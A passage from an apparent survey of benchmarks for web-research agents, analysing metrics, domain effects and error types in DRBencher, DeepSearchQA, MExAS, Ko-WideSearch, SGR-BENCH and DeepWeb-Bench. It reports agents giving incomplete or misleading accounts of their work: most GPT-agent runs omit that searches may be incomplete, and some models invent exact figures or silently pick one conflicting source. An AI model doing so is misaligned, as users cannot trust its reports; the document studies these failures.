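*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) counts facts more explicitly. Its program generates questions that describe an entity through clues and ask for a calculation based on the entity's properties. A question's *Compositional Complexity Index* is E + P, where E is the number of entities the agent must identify and P is the number of properties it must retrieve.

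In one example, the clues describe a mountain and the question asks about the drift of a pendulum. The agent has to identify the mountain as the Zugspitze and find its elevation, 2,962 metres. The index is 2 because the agent needs one entity and one property. In another example, the agent has to identify the city of Los Ángeles in Chile and find its population and area to calculate the population density. The index is 3 because it needs one entity and two properties.

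The index measures how much the agent has to find, but not how hard the calculation is or how obscure the clues are. The population density question has a higher index than the pendulum drift question, even though it takes only one division and the drift question takes a physics formula. The counting rule is also slightly unclear. Lee and colleagues define P as the number of property types needed per entity, so a comparison of two mountains' elevations should have an index of 3. But in their results, every question with several entities has an index of 4 or more, which suggests that they count each lookup separately.

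Lee and colleagues tested six models on 268 questions that people had checked. Mean accuracy was 18.8% at index 2, 11.1% at index 3 and 7.4% at index 4 or more. They had already removed questions that the generating model could solve, which lowered these averages. The listed test settings include no search tool, and they describe models recalling figures from memory. The results therefore apply to models working alone, and the relation between index and difficulty may differ for web agents.

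The downward trend is statistically clear, but the index is a weak predictor of accuracy on any single question. Its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.22, where −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as the index rises. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so the index accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the ranks. Accuracy varies greatly with the subject of the question, as the figures by domain show (number of questions in brackets).

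| Domain | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 37.5% (24) | 15.6% (25) | 20.5% (13) |
| Biochemistry | 34.7% (20) | 6.9% (4) | 6.8% (13) |
| Geophysics | 13.9% (53) | 31.5% (3) | 11.1% (9) |
| Finance | 6.0% (37) | 6.1% (10) | 4.8% (22) |
| Security | 5.6% (3) | 2.3% (12) | 0.6% (20) |
| All | 18.8% (137) | 11.1% (54) | 7.4% (77) |

At index 2, accuracy ranges from about 6% to 37% across subjects, a wider gap than the overall one between the lowest and highest index. The 5.6% for security comes from only three questions, but accuracy is almost as low for finance, which has 37 questions. In finance, the index makes hardly any difference. Finance and history questions have almost the same mean index (2.84 and 2.82), yet the models answered 5.6% of the finance questions correctly and 25.1% of the history questions. Lee and colleagues think finance and security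 questions are probably harder because models rarely see the specialized data behind them, such as tagged company filings and vulnerability scores, during training.

The mix of domains also explains part of the overall decline. Security questions make up 20 of the 77 at index 4 or more, but only 3 of the 137 at index 2. If each domain had the same share of questions at index 4 or more as it has at index 2, accuracy at index 4 or more would be about 10.2% instead of 7.4%. By this calculation, the mix of domains accounts for about a quarter of the drop from 18.8% to 7.4%.

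In the pᵏ model, the index approximates k, while the domain changes p. An accuracy of 18.8% with two items to find implies a p of about 0.43, which predicts accuracies of 8% for three items and 3.5% for four. The observed averages are higher, as expected when easy and hard questions are pooled.

### Results by level on WebAggregatorQA

WebAggregatorQA also has three levels. Wang and colleagues report these results for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages.

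| Level | Questions | GPT-5 correct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 14 (58%) | 16 (67%) |
| 2 | 99 | 24 (24%) | 25 (25%) |
| 3 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 4 (11%) |
| All | 159 | 46 (29%) | 45 (28%) |

Both models did much better at level 1 than at level 2. From level 2 to level 3, Claude's score fell by more than half, while GPT-5's barely changed.

At level 3, GPT-5 solved eight questions and Claude solved four. Both models attempted the same 36 questions, so only those that one solved and the other didn't can show a difference between them. The evidence for GPT-5 would be strongest if it solved the four that Claude solved plus four more. Even then, if each model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of the extra four, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. Overall, the two models' scores differ by one question.

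Wang and colleagues don't say how they assigned questions to levels. They may have counted steps, as Mialon and colleagues did, or used another method. If they sorted questions by the results of earlier test runs, the lower scores at higher levels would partly reflect that sorting. The levels also can't be compared across benchmarks. GPT-5 answered 57.7% of the level 2 questions correctly on the text-only part of GAIA and 24% on WebAggregatorQA.

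### Which operations go with failure?

To find out which operations make questions hard, Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly each type of operation correlates with failure. They used the *phi coefficient*, which measures the association between two yes-or-no properties, in this case whether a question involves a given operation and whether the agent failed the question.

| | Failed | Solved |
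|---|---|---|
| Operation present | a | b |
| Operation absent | c | d |

The coefficient is φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)). It is 1 if agents fail every question with the operation and solve all the others, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the failure rate is the same with and without the operation. It equals the ordinary correlation coefficient when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

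Science analysis and set operations correlated most strongly with failure. The correlations come only from models in Alibaba's Qwen family, and a language model assigned the operation labels. The best Qwen model, which was trained on WebAggregatorQA's training data, answered 42 of the 159 questions correctly in a single attempt, so the correlations depend on a small number of successes.

A larger problem is that operations occur together in the same question. The nine-step question about countries and GDP from the previous section contains five element operations, three set operations and one science analysis. If an agent fails because it finds a wrong population figure in the first step, the failure counts against all three categories. Questions with science analysis may also be longer on average. If so, the label could correlate with failure even if the analysis caused no errors.

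For example, in an invented set of 100 questions, half are short and half are long. Agents fail 50% of the short ones and 90% of the long ones, whether or not the questions include science analysis.

| Questions | Failed with science analysis | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| Long | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 41 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Among short questions, φ is zero, as it is among long ones. For all 100 together, a = 41, b = 9, c = 29 and d = 21, so φ is 0.26. The correlation arises only because most of the long questions include science analysis.

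A low correlation doesn't prove that an operation is easy either. Every question requires some retrieval, so φ is undefined for retrieval because there are no questions without it to compare. Very common operations also have a limited φ. For example, if 95 of 100 questions contain an operation and agents fail 70 of the 100, φ can't exceed 0.35, even if agents solve all five questions without the operation. This could help explain why element operations, which appear in most solutions, correlate less strongly with failure.

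A regression on all the labels at once would separate these influences better. One suitable form is a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of failure:

log(P(fail) / P(solve)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ + γn

Here each x is 1 if the question contains a particular type of operation and 0 otherwise, and n is the total number of operations. Each β then comes from comparing questions with and without one type of operation that have the same n and the same other labels. For the invented questions, with length in place of n, the coefficient for science analysis would be zero. n has to include repeated operations, so the GDP question has n = 9. If n counted only the different labels, it would equal the sum of the x values, and the regression couldn't separate its effect from theirs.

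With 159 questions, such a regression would have to use few variables. Using all 12 subtypes plus n would require estimating 13 coefficients besides the constant, and the best Qwen model answered only 42 questions correctly, or about three correct answers per coefficient. Using the four main categories instead would leave about eight. The regression also can't correct wrong labels or account for sources that are hard to find. A more direct test would keep the facts the same and change only the operation, for example by asking one group of agents to add up the four museums' visitor numbers and another to rank them.

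## How are filtering, intersection and complete lists tested?

Wang and colleagues found that set operations were among the operations most strongly correlated with failure. One likely reason is that a list question doesn't specify how many items the agent has to find. Adding two visitor figures takes two numbers, but to list every museum that meets two conditions, an agent must first find out which museums exist, with no indication of when the list is complete.

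### Three conditions on one list of countries

A question from DeepSearchQA shows the steps. The user wants small countries for a case study on vaccination and asks for all those with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The agent has to use World Bank data for 2023 and leave out countries with no immunization figure for that year. The work has four parts:

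1. Enumerate: get a list of all countries, so that none drops out before the agent has checked it.
2. Check: compare each country's population, life expectancy and immunization rate with the limits.
3. Intersect: keep the countries that meet all three conditions.
4. Stop: decide that no candidates remain.

As with the four museums, the agent needs fewer values if it checks the conditions in turn and only for the countries still on the list. In an invented example with 200 countries, where 15 pass the first check and 8 of those pass the second, it needs 200 + 15 + 8 = 223 values instead of 600. But an early mistake then becomes permanent. If the agent drops a country in the first round because it used an old population figure, it never looks at that country again.

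Small errors in applying a filter can also change the answer. Gupta and colleagues give a solution outline with the conditions "greater than 75" and "greater than 85%", but the question includes both limits, so the outline wrongly excludes a country at exactly 85%. An agent that replaces a missing 2023 figure with the one for 2022 may add a country that the question excludes.

An agent that shortens a list too early can end up with no results. Suppose it has to find the Norwegian museum that opened before 1950 in a list of four, but first keeps only the two most visited, the Birch and the Cedar. Neither meets both conditions, so the intersection is empty. The agent may then report that no such museum exists, even though the correct answer is the Alder and every check it made was correct.

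An agent can apply filters in any order, but whether it filters before or after ranking can change the answer. For example, only one of the two most visited museums, the Cedar, is in Norway, while the two most visited Norwegian museums are the Cedar and the Alder. When a question combines filters with a "top five", the agent therefore has to follow the question's order, and rearranging the steps to save searches can produce a different list.

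### How a list can be 90% right and score zero

If the gold answer has ten items and an agent returns s items, c of them correct, the agent's F1 is 2c / (s + 10).

| Agent's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct items and one wrong one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Nine correct items | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| All ten and one wrong one | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
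| All ten and ten wrong ones | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

F1 distinguishes between the first four answers, which exact match scores the same, but it can make an agent look more dependable than it is. An agent that always gets nine items out of ten right has an average F1 of 0.90 but never returns a fully correct list. The more useful measure depends on the user. Someone choosing a country for a case study can tolerate one omission, while a lawyer looking for every relevant ruling may not be able to.

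### What DeepSearchQA measures

DeepSearchQA reports both measures. Its 900 questions cover 17 fields, and each answer is a single value or a set. Gupta and colleagues compute F1 and also sort every answer into one of four classes. A *fully correct* answer matches the gold set exactly, and a *fully incorrect* one shares nothing with it. A *partially correct* answer contains some of the gold items but not all. An answer that is *correct with extraneous answers* contains all of them plus at least one wrong item.

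The results date from January 2026, and newer models have since replaced these agents. The partially correct share is calculated here from the other three shares.

| Agent | Fully correct | Partially correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
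| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 22.9% | 5.9% | 45.3% | 43.0 |

The best agent's F1 was almost 16 points above its share of fully correct answers. The whole difference comes from the 24% of its answers that were neither fully correct nor fully incorrect. Their average F1 was about 0.66, so most were not near misses like the nine-out-of-ten lists above. This average may be slightly low for lists, because an agent that offers two candidates for a single-answer question gets zero even if one is right.

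The share of fully correct answers rose from 67% with one attempt to 86% with eight. If a question counts as solved when any of the eight answers is right, the agent can often produce a complete list, but a user would still have to work out which of the eight was right.

An agent can miss items because it can't use a source. When asked about the punctuality of US airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently contained all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent came across the same data, continued with other sources and got part of the list right.

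Extra items are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues describe them as hedging, where an agent adds doubtful items to avoid missing a correct one. But an agent that fails to apply a condition also returns extra items. In one of their examples, GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists with papers in a section of an Oxford library, except those who had been Sherardian Professor of Botany. It found the full list but didn't remove the professors. Gupta and colleagues classify this as a failure to stop, but it seems more like a skipped filter.

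An agent can miss items by stopping too soon, or add items that don't belong by continuing too long and drifting into neighbouring topics. To stop at the right point, it has to distinguish items it hasn't found yet from items that don't exist. DeepSearchQA grades only final answers, so its four classes can't show how often errors came from stopping at the wrong point rather than from misapplying a condition.

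An agent can list every qualifying item and still earn no credit. Another question asks which of certain EU countries transported the least freight. The Gemini agent identified every country that met the conditions, but it couldn't find exact tonnages, so it ranked the countries by its own estimates and got the answer wrong.

### The number of candidates

The effort a list question takes depends more on how many candidates the agent has to check than on how long the answer is. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument. Suppose that k of N candidates are correct, and that nothing about a candidate's name or position suggests whether it is correct. An agent that checks candidates one by one then needs, on average, (N + 1) · k / (k + 1) checks to find all the correct ones.

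An agent that checks 100 candidates in random order needs about 51 checks on average to find the correct item if there is only one, and about 81 to find them all if there are four. If the agent can check only T of N candidates, its probability of finding all k correct items is about (T/N)ᵏ when N is large. Checking 50 of the 100 therefore gives it a 50% chance of finding the correct item if there is one, but only a 6% chance of finding all four if there are four.

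These formulas slightly understate the work in an open list question. An agent that knows k can stop at the last correct item. The question about small countries doesn't say how many countries are in the answer, so the agent has to check all N candidates to be sure it hasn't missed any.

People who write gold answers face the same problem. Wu and colleagues asked annotators whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator found no show, and another found a short series. A later, more systematic search found several series with many more episodes. If a gold list is incomplete in this way, an agent that finds a missing item loses precision because the correct item is counted as an error.

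Their benchmark, VERITAS, avoids this with an artificial condition. In the simplest task, an agent has to find which of Google's models on the hosting site Hugging Face has a name with a given MD5 hash. A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from a text, and even a small change in the text gives an unrelated code. No search engine can find the name from its hash, so the agent has to list the models and calculate the hash of each name. The answer is easy to verify, and the question writers don't need a complete list. The drawback is that the task is less realistic, since hardly anyone needs to find a model by its hash.

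### MExAS: complete lists from closed collections

Another way to get a complete gold answer is to use a fixed set of documents. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) gives agents folders of documents instead of the live web. Its ten tasks are built from existing labelled datasets in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. One task is to find every medical paper that reports acute kidney injury as a drug reaction, and another is to find every claim that its accompanying passage contradicts. The full collections range from 4,676 to 290,956 documents, of which roughly 4 to 8% are correct answers.

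The agents could search the files and write programs, but they had no internet access. Enumeration is much easier in this setting than on the web, because every candidate is a file in a folder and the agent can count them. The tasks are filters that an agent can apply to one document at a time, so they don't test intersections.

Each agent did 100 runs, ten per task, and each run used a random half of the collection. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average F1, 64.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 61.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 56.4%. When Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents 100 documents per task, half of them correct answers, F1 rose to between 92.9% and 94.0%.

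They conclude that finding the documents is much harder than judging them. But the two tests also differ in the share of documents that are correct answers, and this alone can lower F1. On the 100-document samples, Opus 5.5's average precision of 94.8% and recall of 93.4% imply that it wrongly accepted about 5% of the irrelevant documents. If it read every document in a collection of 1,000 with 50 correct answers, and made errors at the same rates, it would return about 47 correct documents and 49 wrong ones, giving a precision of 49% and an F1 of about 64%.

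That nearly equals its actual score, but the match is partly a coincidence. In the real runs its precision was higher than this calculation predicts (60.9%) and its recall lower (81.9%). Recall gives clearer evidence about the search because it doesn't depend on how many irrelevant documents surround the correct ones.

| Agent | Recall on 100 documents | Recall on 10% of the collection | Recall on the full collection |
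|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 80.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0% | 84.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 84.2% | 81.2% |

The two GPT agents found a smaller share of the correct documents each time the collection grew. GPT-6 Astra's recall was 77.6% on a quarter of the collection, 70.9% on half and 63.1% on three quarters. Opus 5.5's recall fell by only three points between a quarter of the collection and all of it.

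The difference comes from how the agents searched. The GPT agents, which ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, mostly wrote rules. GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 documents, wrote rules to detect signs of contradiction, such as negations and conflicting numbers, and ran them over the full set of 290,956 claims. Almost 99% of the documents never appeared in the model's context, and it found 2,057 of the 11,638 contradicted claims, a recall of 18%.

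Rules of this kind miss contradictions that don't show in the choice of words. In another task, GPT-6 Astra used a rule to look for claims whose words didn't match the evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings, but the rule missed it because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

When most of a correct document had appeared in an agent's context, the agent returned it 91% of the time. This supports the view that agents miss correct documents mainly because they don't read them. However, the figure may overstate how well agents judge what they read, because they tend to print documents that their rules have already flagged, and these may be easier to judge.

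Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, usually divided the collection among copies of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. On the contradicted claims, it used 179 batches and reached 80% recall. Combining the results also caused errors. The Haiku copies marked 5,161 documents as uncertain, and Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of them before including them all in the answer. Precision was 55%.

Reading the documents is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents with a simple program that passes every document in batches to GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model. The costs below are for all ten tasks on half-size collections. The token ratio is the number of new input and output tokens divided by the length of the collection.

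| System | Cost | Tokens relative to collection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $36 | 0.06 | 64.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $173 | 0.08 | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $317 | 2.56 | 60.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | $29 | 1.61 | 43.5% | 80.8% |

The program had almost the same recall as Opus 5.5 for less than a tenth of the cost, but it returned many more wrong items. A stronger model could check the shorter list it produces. For a closed collection, then, a fixed loop over all the documents solves most of the recall problem, but the agents did not choose to use one efficiently.

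The GPT agents missed the most and also warned users least often. In 184 of their 200 runs, the final message did not mention that the search might be incomplete. Opus 5.5 acknowledged possible gaps in 72 of its 100 runs and mentioned a limitation of its method in another 27.

The precision figures are probably too low for all three agents. Zhang and colleagues had a language model review 1,000 documents that the agents returned but the datasets counted as wrong. The model judged the dataset's label to be wrong in 58.5% of cases. Applying its verdicts for Opus 5.5 task by task would raise that agent's average precision from 61% to about 84%. But the model did not check the documents that agents left out for unlabelled answers, and any such answers would lower recall.

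### When one page holds the whole list

Even a long list takes only a lookup if someone has already published it on one page. Extra conditions can also make the search easier. Wu and colleagues give the example of searching for a Jay Chou song from 2003 that is a ballad, lasts over four minutes and features piano. An agent can put all of these conditions into one query and let the search engine narrow the candidates, rather than list his songs and check each one.

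*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) measured how much it helps to have the whole table on a single page. The benchmark has 228 questions in Korean, each asking for a table. One asks for the elected head of every province after two local elections, with party, turnout, age and vote share. Its table has 34 rows, one for each of 17 provinces in each election. Jeong labels a table *exhaustive-only* if one page holds everything in it and *cross-source* if at least one column requires another page. The election table is cross-source because the results page doesn't list the winners' ages.

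When a language model guessed from the question alone whether a table was exhaustive-only or cross-source, its guesses matched the actual web pages only about 72% of the time. Jeong therefore had an agent open the best page for each table and check which columns it contained. This gave 27 exhaustive-only tables and 201 cross-source ones.

The task and the metrics come from WideSearch, which Wong and colleagues published in 2025. Jeong describes it as 200 hand-built tables with a median of six columns, and reports that even leading agents dropped rows, filled cells wrongly and lost track of where the set ended. Both benchmarks score a table at several levels. *Item-F1* measures whether the agent found the right rows. *Row-F1* counts a row only if all its cells are correct, and *table success* requires the whole table to be correct.

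GPT-5.5 had the best Row-F1 of the 20 models that Jeong tested, at 53.7. Its Item-F1 was 92.8 and its table success was 19.3%. It usually listed the right items but often got at least one fact about an item wrong. Jeong also sorted every table from Claude Opus 4.7 by its first error. The set of rows was substantially wrong in 18% of tables, at least one cell was wrong in another 66%, and 16% were fully correct.

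Single-page tables were much easier. GPT-5.5's Row-F1 was 75.1 on these and 50.8 on cross-source tables. Jeong warns that difficulty explains part of the gap, because all 27 single-page tables are in the easy tier, which has few columns. But a rough check using the published averages shows that the tier accounts for little of it. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9 on the 116 easy tables, so it must have averaged about 54 on the 89 cross-source tables among them. That leaves a gap of about 21 points within the easy tier, compared with 24 overall. Single-page tables may still be simpler in ways that the tiers don't capture.

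The number of rows in a Ko-WideSearch table made almost no difference to Row-F1. The pooled score was 35.4 for tables with 8 to 15 rows, 31.2 for those with 16 to 30, and 35.0 for longer ones. This is compatible with the falling recall in MExAS because a larger MExAS collection has more candidates to rule out, while a longer Ko-WideSearch table has more answers to find. Many of the longest tables list the teams of a sports season, which an agent can go through in order. Longer tables also offer more chances for a mistake, which lowers the chance of a perfect table but doesn't by itself lower Row-F1, because Row-F1 is scored per row.

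More searching was not associated with better tables. Qwen3.6 made 66 tool calls per table and had a Row-F1 of 16, while GPT-5.5 made 33 calls per table. This compares different models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would improve with more searches.

### When the website applies the filter

Many databases let visitors filter by year, region or category. An agent that sets these filters correctly only has to copy the resulting intersection, so the difficulty lies in setting them. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *state-gated retrieval*, because the evidence becomes visible only once the site is in the right state.

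They define it using V(W, s), which is what a website W shows in state s. The evidence for the answer is not in V(W, s₀), where s₀ is the default state, so the agent has to find a sequence of states s₁, …, sₖ that together show all of it. What the agent sees in one state often determines the next setting. In one task, the agent has to take a 2023 article's list of antibody drugs expected to be submitted for approval, then check each against two tables in the 2024 edition to see which had been approved or were under review.

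The benchmark has 100 tasks on specialized public databases. It states each information need twice, once with explicit steps and once as only a goal, and never names the website. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with an F1 of 66.2% for single cells but only 43.4% for complete rows. The phrasing made little difference. Averaged over all systems, explicit steps raised the cell score by about two points and lowered the row score by about two.

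Li and colleagues also read the trajectories of 156 failed runs. In 37.2%, the agent strayed from the right scope, for instance to another reporting period or population. In 27.6%, it applied a criterion that didn't match the question. Only 10.3% went wrong when the agent put together the final answer. Agents had often reached a relevant site but copied real figures from the wrong part of it.

The question about small countries carries the same risk. If an agent leaves a data site set to 2022, it can produce a wrong list from real figures, even if all three filters work correctly. The error is hard to spot in the answer because it leaves no gap or implausible number. It is also hard to classify as a retrieval or composition error, because choosing a filter setting both finds data and applies a condition.

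Average cell F1 was lowest for official statistics (34.3%) and regulatory databases (36.4%), where an answer may depend on selecting the right agency, period, population and product class at once. The average for scholarly archives was 63.1%.

Part of the difficulty may come from the harness. The eight systems in the trajectory audit could search, fetch pages and read PDFs, but they had no browser tool for clicking through a site's menus. Li and colleagues also kept only tasks that a baseline model had made some progress on but not solved, so the overall scores partly reflect that selection. Running a browser agent on the same tasks would show how many scope errors come from misunderstanding the database and how many from being unable to operate it.

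## How is calculation with retrieved numbers tested?

Most questions that need calculation need only simple arithmetic, such as division or subtraction. An agent can still get a percentage wrong, for example by using the wrong year's figure or dividing by the wrong number, and these errors need different fixes.

### Five kinds of numerical error

Suppose a question asks what percentage more visitors the Cedar received in 2025 than the Alder. The correct answer is (620,000 − 340,000) / 340,000, or 82.4%.

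| Error | What the agent does | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Misreads the Cedar's figure as 602,000 | 77.1% |
| Wrong scope | Uses the Alder's figure for 2024, say 310,000 | 100% |
| Wrong formula | Divides by the Cedar's visitors instead of the Alder's | 45.2% |
| Early rounding | Rounds 620,000 / 340,000 to 1.8, then subtracts 1 | 80% |
| Invented precision | Gives an exact figure although the Alder has published only a range, say 300,000 to 380,000 | 82.4% |

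A scope error is the use of a real figure for the wrong period, place, definition or part of a company. In the last row, the sources support only an answer between 63% and 107%, so 82.4% is too precise.

Rounding partway through a calculation differs from rounding the final answer, where reporting 82.35% as 82% loses almost no precision. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, classifies early rounding as a computation error and a correct result with the wrong number of decimals as a display error. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tests models on company filings, has separate labels for precision, units, wrong periods, and correct data combined by a wrong formula or wrong arithmetic.

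Broader error labels can mislead about how well systems calculate. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) examines a contest in which systems receive a company filing and return two values, the figure it reports and the figure implied by its accounting relationships. If only the implied figure is wrong, the contest counts a calculation error. But for one of the three accounting rules behind the cases, the implied figure was the reported figure with its sign reversed in all 110 practice cases.

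One of the two joint winners made 15 errors in 680 cases, of which the contest labelled three as extraction errors and 12 as calculation errors. Fourteen of the 15 fell under the sign rule, so at least 11 of those 14 were labelled as calculation errors. If the test cases followed the same pattern as the practice cases, those 11 cases needed no arithmetic.

### DRBencher: computing the answer first

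In WebAggregatorQA, an agent explores the web and then writes a question about what it found. The program behind DRBencher works in the opposite direction and computes the answer before the question exists. Lee and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Choose an entity. The program searches Wikidata for entities with numerical properties, such as mountains with a recorded elevation. Wikidata is a public *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between entities.
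2. Compute the answer. The program picks a formula that fits the available properties and runs it as code.
3. Collect clues. The program follows links up to two steps away from the entity, and a language model turns them into descriptive facts. At least three facts, each from a different chain of links, must agree with both Wikidata and Wikipedia.
4. Write the question. The model combines the clues with the calculation but leaves out the entity's name.
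5. Validate. The program runs the code again and discards questions that are ambiguous or that contain the name or the answer.
6. Filter. The program discards questions that the generating model, gpt-oss-120b, solves in at least half of ten attempts from memory, or in at least half of ten attempts with a browser, other tools and Python. It also removes near-duplicates.

The running example is a question about atmospheric pressure on Mount Fuji. The agent has to recognize the mountain from the clues, find its elevation, choose the formula and calculate the pressure. A common formula for pressure at elevation h is P = P₀e^(−h/H), where P₀ is the pressure at sea level, 101.3 kilopascals, and H is about 8,430 metres for air at 15°C. Mount Fuji is 3,776 metres high, so the formula gives about 64.8 kilopascals at the summit.

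A version of the formula that allows for air getting colder with height gives 63.5 kilopascals, about 2% less. DRBencher accepts numerical answers within 2% of the gold answer, except for history questions, which need an exact match. If the question doesn't specify the formula, an agent could be marked wrong for using a reasonable one.

Formulas also differ in how much an input error changes the result. An elevation wrong by 170 metres, or 4.5%, changes the pressure by about 2%. Population density is population divided by area, so a population figure 3% too high makes the density 3% too high, which is outside the tolerance. A model with the same percentage error in both inputs can therefore pass the pressure question and fail the density question.

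Computing the answer with code prevents arithmetic errors by the question writer, but the data can still be outdated or the clues unclear. Of the 354 generated questions, 268 remained after people checked them.

### What the DRBencher results measure

Six models each answered every question three times. The table shows the share of runs in which the model named the right entity and the share in which it gave the right answer.

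| Model | Entity correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.5% | 17.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8% | 10.0% |

Opus 4.6 lost most of its points after identifying the right entity. It answered correctly in at most 23% of the runs in which it named that entity. On finance questions, the six models named the right entity in 87% of runs but answered only 5.6% correctly. On security questions, they named it in 82% of runs and answered 1.6% correctly. In biochemistry, they named the right entity less often (64%) but answered correctly more often (22%).

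These scores don't show what went wrong after a model named the entity. It could have used a wrong property value, chosen the wrong formula or made an arithmetic error. In their introduction, Lee and colleagues name property retrieval as the main bottleneck, but in their results they name both property retrieval and computation.

The listed test settings include no browser or code tool, so the models also had to recall figures from memory and do the arithmetic themselves. A model that misremembered a company's revenue couldn't check it against the filing.

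Even if wrong property values were the main problem, this would show that models often don't remember specialized figures, not that web agents fail to find them. The only evidence about browsing comes from the filter, which kept a question only if gpt-oss-120b failed more than half of its attempts even with a browser and Python. Other agents may do much better.

Access to sources can change scores a lot. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark by the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. Leading models of early 2026 answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. Agents given the bulletins averaged 34.1%. Converting the bulletins into a structured format raised scores by a further 16.1% in relative terms, so part of the difficulty was reading figures from old tables.

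### DeepWeb-Bench: calculation with live sources

The models in DeepWeb-Bench had to find their own sources. Xie and colleagues gave nine models tools for searching, opening pages and reading PDFs, but none for running code. For each of the 100 tables, a model had up to 200 tool calls and 30 minutes to fill in 64 cells. Domain experts prepared the reference answers, which cite an average of 3.2 web addresses per cell. Answers that must be derived take an average of 2.8 steps.

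By default, a precise answer earns one point if it is within 10% of the correct value for amounts of money and ratios, or within two percentage points for percentages. An answer outside these limits earns half a point if it has the right sign and direction. If no authoritative source supports a figure, the agent has to answer "not available", and any exact number scores zero.

The table gives average scores for five of the nine models and for all nine together.

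| Model | Overall | Retrieval | Derivation | Calibration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.4% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 34.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.8% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 31.1% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.7% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 29.8% | 27.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 28.2% | 34.2% | 27.1% | 29.6% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.8% | 26.2% | 15.4% | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| All nine | 27.2% | 32.8% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 26.2% |

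Two annotators also sorted 500 failing cells into five failure modes, with separate results for the four strongest models and the other five.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Top four | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete derivation | Finds the right inputs but combines them wrongly | 31% | 24% |
| Hallucinated precision | Gives an exact value where the sources support only a range or nothing | 22% | 38% |
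| Silent source choice | Picks one of several conflicting sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
| Scope drift | Departs from the scope set by the question | 15% | 12% |
| Retrieval gap | Fails to find an authoritative source that is publicly available | 14% | 12% |

One cell was for the gross margin of Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 chips, a figure the company doesn't publish. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered 52.3% based on a blog post, an example of hallucinated precision, and scored zero. Opus 4.7 answered that the figure was not available and earned the full point. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40 to 55% with an estimation method and earned half a point. According to the browsing logs, the three models had searched comparable sources.

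In one example of silent source choice, MiniMax M2.7 was asked how the average price of XPeng's cars had changed. It found two authoritative sources that defined the segment differently, but reported one exact value without mentioning the other. The reference answer was a fall of 3 to 8%. The agent had all the evidence it needed, so more searching wouldn't have fixed this answer.

### The BYD calculation

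Xie and colleagues illustrate incomplete derivation with the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle. The calculation needs three figures from 2024: revenue of the car segment (602 billion yuan), the segment's gross margin (20.2%) and the number of passenger vehicles delivered (4.27 million). The formula is

gross profit per vehicle = segment revenue × segment margin / vehicles delivered.

GPT-5.5 reportedly found all three figures but multiplied the car segment's margin by BYD's total revenue of 777 billion yuan. That margin doesn't necessarily apply to BYD's other businesses. GPT-5.5 earned half a point, while Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the segment's revenue and earned full credit.

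The published figures don't fit this account. The reference answer is 38,200 yuan, with an accepted range of 35,000 to 42,000.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segment revenue | 602 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million | 28,480 yuan |
| Total revenue | 777 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million | 36,760 yuan |

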